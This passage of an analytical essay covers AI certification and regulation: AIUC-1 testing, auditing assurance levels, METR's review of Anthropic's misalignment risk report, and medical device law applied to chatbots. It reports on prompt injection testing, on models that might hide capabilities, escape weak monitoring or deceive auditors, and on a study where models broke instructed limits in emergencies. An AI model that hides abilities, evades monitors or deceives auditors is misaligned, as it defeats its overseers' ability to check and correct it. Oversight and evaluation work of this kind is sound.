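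The company seeking the certificate chooses and pays the certification body, as Gujarat's factories once chose and paid their auditors. Certification bodies may have less incentive to be lenient than those auditors did, because adding a missing procedure usually costs a company less than fixing a polluting chimney, so the company gains less from a false pass.

### A certificate tied to insurance

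AIUC-1 comes closer to testing what an AI system does. It is a standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. AIUC, the start-up that writes it, launched publicly in July 2025. In an interview with Fortune (2025), co-founder Rune Kvist compared the company's role to independent crash testing. The article also likened the company to the early UL, which grew out of fire insurance.

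According to Schellman, an auditing firm, AIUC first helps a company seeking certification close any gaps in its policies and technical safeguards. It then tests the agent for problems such as made-up information, leaks of private data, harmful answers and unsafe use of other software. It also tries prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read. Schellman then audits the evidence against the standard. Schellman says AIUC issues the certificate and repeats the tests every quarter.

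Quarterly tests, like UL's four factory visits a year, could miss many changes to software that its developer can update overnight. The certificate also covers a particular agent, not the general model it may be built on. For example, a certificate for an airline's customer-service agent would be no evidence about the medical advice given by a general assistant that runs on the same model.

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to get an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. The policy covers what the company's voice agents do when customers use them. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks. A buyer who knows only the number of tests can't tell how many the agent failed, or how many failures AIUC allows.

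*Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, an enthusiastic profile of the start-up (AIUC), says that the price of the insurance depends on the audit. This could make AIUC stricter than an ordinary certifier if it loses money when an agent it has certified fails. How strict would depend on which losses the policy covers and who pays them.

AIUC also does more itself than the crash-test comparison suggests. It writes the standard, helps companies meet it, tests their agents and issues the certificates. Schellman says it acts only as an assessor and does not advise the companies it audits, which gives some protection against leniency. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* advertises certification to the same standard, so companies can choose their examiner, which has both advantages and risks.

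AIUC also has close links with Anthropic, a leading AI developer. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that AIUC's founders came from Anthropic, the consultancy McKinsey and two AI safety organisations, and that Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, invested in its first funding round. These links may have brought expertise that few other certifiers have, but they would also be a conflict of interest if AIUC certified Anthropic's Claude.

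### Is there a seal for the public?

Very few people who use an assistant will read an audit report, so a seal for the public has to be simple. Papakonstantinou and colleagues found that only one of their ten examples, the Swiss Digital Initiative's Digital Trust Label, gave buyers a strong signal. They thought IEEE CertifAIEd, a certification programme from an engineers' association, was moving in the same direction. Neither requires evidence that an AI system benefits the people it is meant to serve.

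None of the ten was a health-sector or child-safety seal. The examples were chosen for variety, so this doesn't prove that no such seal exists. But a parent or patient choosing between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini has no seal to look for that is nearly as familiar as UL's. A useful seal would probably need a narrow scope, because "safe health advice" could mean almost anything. For example, a patient with two prescriptions could learn something definite from a seal certifying that a chatbot warns about a published list of dangerous drug combinations.

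In July 2026, Papakonstantinou and colleagues proposed an independent certificate that would cover AI systems as people use them, not only the models inside them. It would have tiers, like the LEED rating for green buildings, which lets a building earn certification without doing well on every measure. An AI system could reach the lowest tier with good safety and transparency, but would need evidence of benefits over time to go higher.

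One objection is that certifiers couldn't measure enough to make the certificate meaningful. The researchers reply that developers already have test results, monitoring logs and incident records, which a certifier could standardise and check. This works for the lowest tier. But the higher tiers would depend on measuring whether an AI system benefits people, and the same paper says there is no mature and widely used way to do that. Until someone develops one, the new certificate might add little to the existing ones.

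Another objection is that elected governments should set the rules. The researchers accept that law has more force and democratic authority, but they think it often comes too late to affect what companies do. In their scheme, the law sets a minimum, standards turn it into technical requirements, and certifiers check whether products meet them. Certifiers could start before the law is ready, but they would be working without its protections. TRUSTe's record with websites shows what can happen to a voluntary seal when no one checks the certifier.

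The hardest objection to answer is that buyers may not care about certificates. Papakonstantinou and colleagues concede that people often choose AI products for their price, speed, convenience or brand, so they want large buyers, insurers and investors to consider the certificate in their own decisions. In a survey they cite of 56 venture capital practitioners, 73% thought that companies with more responsible AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Investors like these might use a certificate. Someone using a free assistant at home has nobody to check certificates for them, and would benefit only if the developer improved the same product to satisfy its business customers.

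### How deeply should an auditor look?

A certificate based on a company's own records can't be more reliable than those records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent auditors secure access to information that the most advanced AI developers don't publish.

The proposed audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Unintended behaviour includes errors that hurt the user, so bad medical advice would be covered. The auditors would examine the whole company, because a model can do harm inside the company before its release, and testing the model alone wouldn't show whether someone could steal it.

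The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
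| AAL-3 | Risks across the company, taking still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | All this, and that the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Auditors need more access at higher levels. This can include the model's internal workings, the training process, records of how the company uses its computing power and who made which decisions, and interviews with staff. Computing records, for example, could show that a company had trained a large model it hadn't mentioned. To protect trade secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise it for them.

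Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to hold until one of the conditions it depends on changes, rather than for a fixed term. The auditor would list those conditions. Automated checks would monitor the parts that change quickly, such as the model's settings, and a new release or a serious incident would trigger another review. This suits software much better than the five-year certificate for medical devices does, but it would be harder for the public to follow, because an assistant could lose its approval overnight and regain it a week later.

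The paper favors private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, arguing that governments alone would probably lack the expertise, staff and flexibility to keep standards high. The FAA's experience with Boeing supports this. But private auditors could face the same shortage of experts, and the paper itself identifies the need for many more auditors as one of the most urgent problems.

The proposal still gives governments a large role. It calls for a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms. The government would approve its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The paper also recommends standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. It says alternatives to having the company pay its auditor need urgent study.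 Gujarat's results suggest that the scheme should be conditional on finding one, but the paper doesn't make it so.

Many of the paper's contributors could gain from its advice, because a law requiring these audits would bring some of their employers a lot of work. The lead author works at AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, and others work at UL Solutions, AIUC and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models. The contributors signed as individuals, and most did not necessarily agree with every claim.

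### METR's review of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a review in October 2026 that shows what an outside assessment can currently achieve. METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's report on catastrophic risks from its own models. Misalignment means an AI system acting on aims that its developers did not intend.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities that they could hide, and that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to exist undetected. It also argued that safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent milder or less consistent misalignment from causing a catastrophe. From these claims, Anthropic concluded that the risk was low. Its previous report had called the risk very low, according to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*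 (2026).

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of this argument. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included material withheld from the public, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted or blocked the review but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions.

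METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. If METR is right, the risk will grow as the models improve, whereas a risk kept low by good safeguards may stay low for some time.

Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some of the withheld examples made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

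A reviewer who works only from a company's report can find weak arguments in it, but not problems that the company has missed or left out. According to the blog commentary, Anthropic had recently disclosed that its filters against help with chemical and biological weapons had an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier. METR's review would probably have missed a similar gap in the monitoring unless Anthropic had already found it. On Brundage's scale, the review would reach AAL-1 at best.

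The review also covers only models that existed on 15 July 2026, about three months before METR published it. It does not assess whether Claude gives good advice about medicines, pensions or wiring. A company that put "reviewed by METR" next to its assistant would be telling the truth, but many users would misunderstand the label.

METR has since had much better access. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, and Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

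In November METR published two assessments, based on extensive private data, of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July. But it found that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions about risk. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that the details could help other developers advance faster, which may well be true. It allowed METR to say that material had been redacted and to describe in general terms what was missing. This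 is more than Europe's notified bodies disclosed about heart devices under the old directive, but less than the FDA publishes when it approves one. The public has to rely more on METR's honesty and judgement as METR learns more that it can't publish.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this trust is misplaced, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, and the two organisations are too close. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

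METR has criticised Anthropic in public, which is good evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. That is weaker evidence of what METR would do if a harsh finding could cost Anthropic billions of dollars or end METR's access. Gyges makes a stronger case about authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers, while METR can publish a warning but can't order Anthropic to stop using a model.

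## Can law built on intended use reach an assistant with no fixed use?

Law built on intended use only partly covers general-purpose assistants. The FDA can order a dangerous medical device off the market, but whether software counts as a device usually depends on what its maker intends it for. A company that offers an assistant for almost anything, and warns users not to rely on it for diagnosis, can probably stay outside European device law. In practice, such companies have stayed outside American device law too, no matter how many people use their assistants as a doctor. Laws on professional licences, companion chatbots and deceptive business practices cover some of what device law misses.

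### One answer from three products

Suppose a 58-year-old man types that his chest has felt tight since he climbed the stairs and that his left arm aches. Three products give him the same answer: he may be having a heart attack, and he should call an ambulance and chew an aspirin unless he is allergic.

The first product is a symptom checker that its maker advertises for diagnosing heart problems. The second is a general assistant with a notice that it does not provide medical diagnosis. The third is the same assistant inside a branded health feature, to which the man has uploaded his medical records.

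| Product | US device law | EU device law |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom checker sold for diagnosis | A device | A device that a notified body must assess |
| General assistant with a disclaimer | Arguable, but the FDA leaves it alone | Probably not a device |
| Same assistant with a health feature | A stronger case, but the FDA leaves it alone | Depends on what the maker says the feature is for |

A wrong answer would be equally dangerous from any of them.

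### How the US decides what a maker intends

The US device statute covers products intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The federal regulation *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR) defines intended use as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the label. The FDA can therefore infer intent from evidence and doesn't have to accept a disclaimer. Since 2021 the regulation has expressly included a product's design as evidence. The law firm Sidley (2021) lists other kinds, including a product's well-known uses and abuses, internal company documents and claims the company never made in public.

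Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), a maker's intent may also be shown by its knowledge that people use its product for a purpose it neither labels nor advertises. There is an exception for devices that the FDA has already authorised or exempted from premarket notification, so a maker's knowledge that doctors use its approved stent in an unapproved way isn't enough on its own to show intent. A general assistant that the FDA has neither authorised nor exempted can't rely on this exception. But the maker's knowledge doesn't necessarily show intent, so the FDA would still have to make its case.

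The case for applying intended-use law is stronger for a health feature. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 and Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare four days later, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Both let users connect their medical records. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health supports medical care and is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

*Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), an article by two student writers at the Petrie-Flom Center, Harvard's health law centre, argues that this disclaimer fails. OpenAI knows that people ask ChatGPT about their health, the feature tailors its answers to their records, and no effective safeguard stops them from using it for diagnosis. The article treats the missing safeguards as a deliberate design choice, and therefore as evidence of intent.

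That last step is the weakest, because a missing safeguard may show only that a company tolerates a use, not that it wants it. Search engines don't stop people from diagnosing themselves either. The feature for uploading medical records is much better evidence, because OpenAI built it specifically for health questions.

The article also concludes that the FDA should be obliged to act, but a court probably wouldn't force it to. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing lethal injection wanted the FDA to stop states from using drugs for a purpose it had never approved. The US Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. ChatGPT Health could therefore legally be a device without being regulated as one.

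### What the FDA leaves alone

In 2016 Congress removed some software from the definition of a device, including certain tools that help health professionals make decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that doesn't bind the agency or companies, explains the four conditions these tools must meet to be excluded. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from medical information, such as symptoms or published studies. It must support a professional's judgement without replacing it, and it must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation.

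None of the three chest-pain products qualifies, because they advise a patient. Under the guidance, software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. The products would also have trouble qualifying if a doctor used them, since the FDA thinks a professional in an emergency is unlikely to have time to review the software's reasoning. For example, the agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble for a doctor to consider, but it will oversee software that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours.

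Software that warns a pharmacist about a drug interaction can fall outside device law, but software intended to give the same warning to the patient taking the drugs cannot. This distinction is reasonable because a pharmacist is more likely than a patient to notice a bad warning. Yet a patient can get the same warning from a general assistant that the FDA has never examined.

*From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, a 2026 paper on misdiagnosis, argues that language models fail the fourth condition even when doctors use them. A doctor can't usefully inspect how a model calculates the probability of each next word. If the doctor asks for its reasons, the explanation is just more output, and its citations may be invented or may not support the claim. This is a serious problem for an unfamiliar diagnosis, but it seems less serious for a drug interaction that a doctor can look up in a minute. The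 FDA also asks only for a plain description of the method, data and testing, not an account of every calculation.

Wellness products have a separate exemption. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), the agency doesn't check whether low-risk products that help people sleep, exercise or manage stress are devices. A product loses the exemption if its advertising, interface or functions include guidance on treating a disease. It can suggest that someone with an unusual reading see a professional, but it can't name a disease in that suggestion. An assistant that tells the man he may be having a heart attack is therefore well outside the policy, although naming the danger may persuade him to call an ambulance.

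The FDA also chooses not to enforce the rules against some low-risk software that is legally a device. Some symptom checkers can therefore avoid review, including those that use a checklist of common symptoms to list possible conditions and suggest when to see a doctor. The maker of one sold for diagnosing heart attacks, however, would have a hard time arguing that it was low-risk.

The clearest statement of policy on general assistants came from Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, in a television interview in January 2026. MeriTalk reported him saying that if something simply provides information, like ChatGPT or Google, "we're not going to outrun that lion". He added that the agency would guard against major safety concerns. Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation* reports that his main exception was for products that claim to be medical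 grade.

"Simply providing information" is a poor test for the chest-pain answer, which gives the man both information about heart attacks and advice on what to take. Makary's test also isn't in the statute, so a later commissioner could enforce the law differently without Congress changing it.

### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Under its proposed framework, risk depends on how strongly the software directs a person's actions and how much harm a wrong output could do. The chest-pain answer would score high on both.

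But the framework would apply only to products that already count as devices. The law firm Covington, in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), notes that the FDA left open which functions count as devices. The agency's web page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years.

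Some of the FDA's ideas could suit general assistants if the law covered them. The agency is considering an approach, inspired by how doctors qualify, that would test a product's competence before release and monitor it afterwards. It might accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for stronger monitoring. The maker of the finished device would have to evaluate it, while the developer of the underlying model could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information.

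Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the FDA received hundreds of comments. Business groups want the scope of regulation to be narrow. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two-part risk framework in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but insists that it shouldn't cover software outside the statutory definition. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

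The same outlet reported in September that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that used AI, but none that used generative AI. One lawyer described most generative AI health tools as "dancing around" the space the FDA regulates. A company that seeks approval takes on costs that the maker of a general assistant avoids, even when both products answer the same question.

### Can instructions keep a model outside device law?

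A maker might try to solve the problem by telling its model not to behave like a medical device. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested this with 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. They told each model that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office and did not have FDA authorisation. They also told it that it could support a professional's judgement but must not give specific directives, especially in an emergency.

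The researchers then asked for advice on preventive care and, after that, on an emergency: cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, a stroke or an opioid overdose. Finally, they posed as a desperate intern who didn't know what to do. They ran each of the five scenarios five times, giving 25 answers per model to each kind of request. They repeated everything with 48 examples from FDA guidance added to the instructions.

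| Share of answers that were device-like | GPT-4, instructions only | GPT-4, with examples | Llama-3, instructions only | Llama-3, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Plea from the "intern" | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The models followed the rules when little was at stake and often broke them in emergencies. Five scenarios are too few to explain why the examples seemed to help with GPT-4 and have the opposite effect with Llama-3. Both models are now old, and the researchers tested only instructions, not the filters that a developer might add. Still, the results are a good reason not to accept a written instruction as proof that a product stays within its intended use.

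Weissman and colleagues defined "device-like" by what the output could do, regardless of what the maker intended, so their study doesn't show that either model was legally a device. A 2024 preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, had called such output a violation of the FDA's requirements, but the published abstract dropped that claim.

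Breaking the rules was also often the better response. Telling a bystander to give naloxone for an opioid overdose is a specific directive, but it is also standard first aid. The paper describes all the models' suggestions as clinically appropriate, but in its own table of examples, Llama-3's advice for a severe allergic reaction, a stroke and an overdose includes giving aspirin. Aspirin treats neither an allergic reaction nor an overdose, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding. An overseer that counted only device-like answers would not distinguish the naloxone advice from the aspirin advice.

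Weissman and colleagues suggest that regulators may need a new kind of authorisation for general decision support that is not tied to one medical purpose. They also mention authorising the firm instead of each product. They acknowledge that nobody knows the best way to assess a system with such broad uses, and that authorising firms would give uncertain guarantees about safety.

### Should a general assistant need approval?

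Supporters of approval argue that the law should follow what a product does. In *If a therapy bot walks like a duck*, Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues (2025) apply this argument to language models that act like therapists, citing documented harms that include suicides. Co-author Stephen Gilbert had earlier told MEDICA, a medical trade fair, that users had no way to be sure of the quality or consistency of a chatbot's clinical information. If two products give the same advice to the same patient, it is hard to see why a sentence in the terms of service should exempt one of them.

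The FDA's policy on platforms offers a closer comparison than the usual reply, which likens an assistant to a medical encyclopaedia or a search engine that people consult without anyone's approval. Under its 2022 software policy, the FDA doesn't treat a phone as a medical device merely because it can run medical apps. But a phone's maker doesn't write what the app tells the patient, whereas an assistant's developer supplies the system that composes the advice. An assistant also tailors its advice to one person's symptoms, which an encyclopaedia can't do.

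A better objection to approval concerns what people would do without the assistant. Suppose 100 people with heart attacks ask an assistant about their symptoms, and 95 then call an ambulance. Now suppose its maker blocks medical questions while waiting for approval. If only 80 would have called without the assistant, the block means 15 fewer people call. If 97 would have called, the assistant was doing harm, and the block means two more people call. Supporters and opponents of approval often disagree about this comparison without having measured it.

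Requiring approval for every medical answer would also be impractical under the present system, in which the FDA weighs evidence for a stated use. An assistant has thousands of medical uses and may change every few weeks. This is a good argument against putting the whole assistant through device approval, but it applies much less to reviewing a few dangerous functions, such as advice on urgent symptoms.

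### European device law

EU device law depends even more on the manufacturer's words. It defines a device's intended purpose by what the manufacturer states on the label and in the instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. The 2017 regulation's introductory text excludes general-purpose software even when people use it in healthcare. The EU's Court of Justice similarly held in 2012 that equipment that recorded brain activity was a medical device only if its manufacturer intended it for a medical purpose.

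In 2017 the same court decided that software that checks a patient's data for drug interactions and excessive doses is a device. A company selling that function must therefore comply with device law. A general assistant that performs the same check when someone asks may fall outside that law, because its maker never presented the check as an intended use.

Once software has a medical purpose, EU law is strict. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment normally falls into at least the second-lowest risk class, and into the highest if a wrong decision could cause death. Either way, a notified body must assess it. A tool for diagnosing heart attacks could easily end up in the highest class.

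A general model can still power an approved device if a manufacturer narrows its use. Prof Valmed uses a version of ChatGPT to help clinicians search a curated collection of guidelines and research. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, in 2025 it became the first language model tool with a CE mark in the second-highest risk class. The certificate covers Prof Valmed but not ChatGPT.

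Declaring a narrow purpose for a model doesn't remove its other abilities. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that these general abilities conflict with the EU's approach to risk management, in which a manufacturer identifies and reduces a device's risks. If a tool is meant to search heart guidelines, its manufacturer can list what might go wrong in that use, but can't easily do the same for every other question a doctor could ask the model.

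### What the EU's AI Act adds

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from AI systems with high-risk uses. The developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the developer must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 calculations.

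These duties apply to the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini whatever people use them for. But they don't require a notified body or require anyone to check before release how often an assistant gives good advice about chest pain.

A system can become high-risk in two ways. The first applies to products, such as medical devices, that already need an outside assessment, and it involves a notified body. The second applies to a list of sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. Providers check their own compliance for most of these uses, and only certain biometric systems may need a notified body.

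A general assistant can fall outside both routes even when its advice concerns the same subject as a listed use. The list covers systems intended to help judges interpret the law or to score people's creditworthiness. It doesn't cover an assistant that tells a tenant whether to fight an eviction or advises someone to move their pension. The developer then avoids the Act's high-risk requirements on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, though it must still make sure users know they are dealing with AI.

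An organisation that gives another company's general assistant a high-risk purpose takes on the duties of a high-risk provider, as a hospital would if it turned the assistant into a triage system. This puts responsibility on the organisation that chose the use, but it doesn't help someone who uses the assistant at home.

EU lawmakers delayed the high-risk rules in 2026 and left the main dates for general-purpose models unchanged.

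| AI Act rules | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| European Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses on the list | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Medical devices may never face some of these requirements directly, because the Commission's proposed revision of device law would move these devices to a part of the AI Act where most high-risk rules don't apply automatically. This helps explain why Germany's testing companies warned about weaker safety requirements for AI.

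### Licences and chatbot laws

In practice, professional licensing laws often depend on what the seller claims, even though they start from the activity and so might seem better suited to an assistant. In 1999 a federal court in Texas found that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people write legal documents, amounted to practising law without a licence. The state legislature quickly exempted software with a clear statement that it was no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court threw out the ban on the program.

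Several states have limited AI therapy. A 2025 Illinois law reserves therapy for licensed professionals and bars them from letting AI make treatment decisions on its own. Nevada prohibits AI providers from claiming that their systems can provide mental healthcare. California bars AI products from using titles or designs that falsely suggest a licensed professional is giving the care. These laws deal well with a chatbot that calls itself a therapist, but are less certain to reach a general assistant that discusses someone's depression at length without using the word "therapy". MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users said they had used one for mental health.

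California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, covers systems *capable* of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over many conversations, with exceptions for products such as customer-service bots. A general assistant could fall within that definition even if its maker sells it for office work. Operators must have a protocol for responding to suicidal users and must remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to AI. The law requires a response to one recognisable danger but sets no general standard for the quality of what the chatbot says.

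Financial rules often depend on whether advice is personal. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the US Supreme Court let an unregistered publisher sell investment newsletters because he didn't tailor them to individual clients. EU law likewise defines investment advice as a personal recommendation. An assistant that asks about someone's age, savings and debts before suggesting a fund looks much more like an adviser than a newsletter, but it is less clear whether its developer is legally in the business of giving that advice.

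State laws on AI also face a political threat. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge those it considers too burdensome. The order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the laws stay in force unless a court or Congress overrides them.

### The attorneys general against OpenAI

Under consumer protection law, the government usually has to show that a company misled people or treated them unfairly. It doesn't have to prove that a product is a medical device or that its maker is practising medicine. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused DoNotPay of advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human lawyer. The company settled for $193,000 and agreed to stop making such claims without evidence.

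The cases against OpenAI are much broader. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading" protections for different ages and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

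The states still have to prove these allegations. Even a strong set of harmful conversations would not show how often ChatGPT gives such answers, or that OpenAI's public statements were deceptive. The states would have to connect the harm to what the company promised, concealed or unfairly failed to prevent.

If deception or unfairness claims succeed, courts could order changes to a product that the FDA has left alone. But this oversight mostly begins after people have been hurt. Deception claims give companies a reason to promise less, which makes their marketing more honest without making the assistant safer. Unfairness claims can reach beyond marketing, though a company may argue that users could have avoided the harm by heeding its warnings.

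### Five ways to trigger regulation

Lawmakers who want to cover general assistants have to choose what brings a product under the rules.

| Trigger | Chest-pain products it would cover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's claims | The symptom checker, and perhaps the health feature | The maker can reword its claims |
| Foreseeable use | All three | Almost every use of an assistant is foreseeable |
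| Actual use | All three, if enough people ask about symptoms | Someone must measure the use |
| Capability | The assistant, with or without the health feature | The tests may address a different danger |
| Deployment | Any of them, once a clinic adopts it | Home users have no deployer |

A company's claims about what its product is for are the easiest regulatory trigger to apply, and they let the company know in advance which rules it must follow. They work well for a coffee maker, which buyers mostly use as advertised.

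A legal test based on foreseeable use would remove the advantage of a disclaimer. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a state bill on AI auditing, shows how such a test might read. Under the bill's June text, the strictest standards would be based on a system's intended purpose, its foreseeable uses and misuses, the people affected and the severity of possible harm. This list is sensible for an examiner, but if it determined what the law covers, nearly everything would be covered. Lawmakers could narrow the scope by naming a few functions, such as advice on urgent symptoms or drug interactions.

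Capability thresholds suit dangers that come from a model's general power. The same analysis quotes Dario Amodei's proposal for mandatory outside testing of models above a set level of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. An assistant could pass the tests in all four areas and still give the man with chest pain bad advice.

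Which products an actual-use rule covered would depend heavily on how it measured use. Suppose a general assistant answers 500 million questions a day, 1% of them about symptoms, and a specialised symptom checker answers 20,000, all about symptoms. A rule for products with at least 10% medical questions would cover the checker and miss the assistant, although the assistant answers 250 times as many symptom questions. A rule based on the number of medical questions would cover the assistant but might miss the checker, so it would work better as an addition to claim-based rules than as a replacement.

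The developer would have to count how many people use its assistant for diagnosis, since only it has the conversations. An outsider would need a way to check the totals without reading people's private medical conversations. Current US law discourages developers from counting, because the figures may become evidence of intent. A law that required the developers of all large assistants to report these figures, and did not treat the report itself as proof of intent, would remove that deterrent.

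## Can open-ended advice be tested well enough to certify?

A certifier can test an assistant well enough to certify narrow kinds of advice, such as warnings about a fixed list of dangerous drug combinations. No affordable test can show that an assistant gives safe advice on everything people ask. A public agency would face most of the same limits, though it could demand data that a certifier has to negotiate for.

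A toaster is much easier to test than open-ended advice. Its main hazards are shock, fire and burns, and an engineer can try every setting, jam the lever and measure how hot the case gets. If the factory keeps to the design, a few samples can represent a million toasters.

Copies of an AI assistant are even more alike than toasters of the same design, but users can type anything into an assistant. It may also answer the same question differently the next time, because assistants normally choose their words partly at random. A tester can therefore sample only a tiny share of the possible conversations.

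### What a clean result proves

If a certifier examines 3,000 conversations, picked independently and at random from the kind users really have, and finds no serious failure, the true failure rate may still be above zero. An assistant that failed in 0.1% of conversations would have a 0.999^3,000, or about 5%, chance of producing 3,000 clean ones. A higher failure rate would make that result even less likely, so statisticians would call 0.1% the 95% upper bound. As a rule of thumb, the bound after *n* clean tests is 3 divided by *n*.

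| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Daily failures not ruled out, at a million conversations a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The assistant that passed 3,000 tests might cause no failures, but the tests can't rule out as many as 1,000 a day. To show a failure rate below one in a million, the certifier would need about three million tests without a failure. A single failure would raise the upper bound to about 1.6 in a million.

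The figure of a million conversations a day is hypothetical and may be too low. OpenAI says more than 40 million people consult ChatGPT about health every day, according to Michigan Public's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026).

If doctors marked all three million test answers at five minutes each, the marking would take 250,000 hours, or a year's work for about 125 doctors. Software could screen the answers first. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, doctors would have only about 3,000 answers to check, which would take 250 hours. But if the software also missed half of the dangerous answers, the certifier would need six million tests to get the same bound.

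Trials with real patients are much smaller than this. In one study, a Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 patients while doctors watched every conversation, and the doctors never had to stop one on preset safety grounds (Live Well News, *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients*, 2026). That is a good result for a cautious first trial, but the upper bound on the rate of such stops is still about 3%.

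### When real use differs from the test

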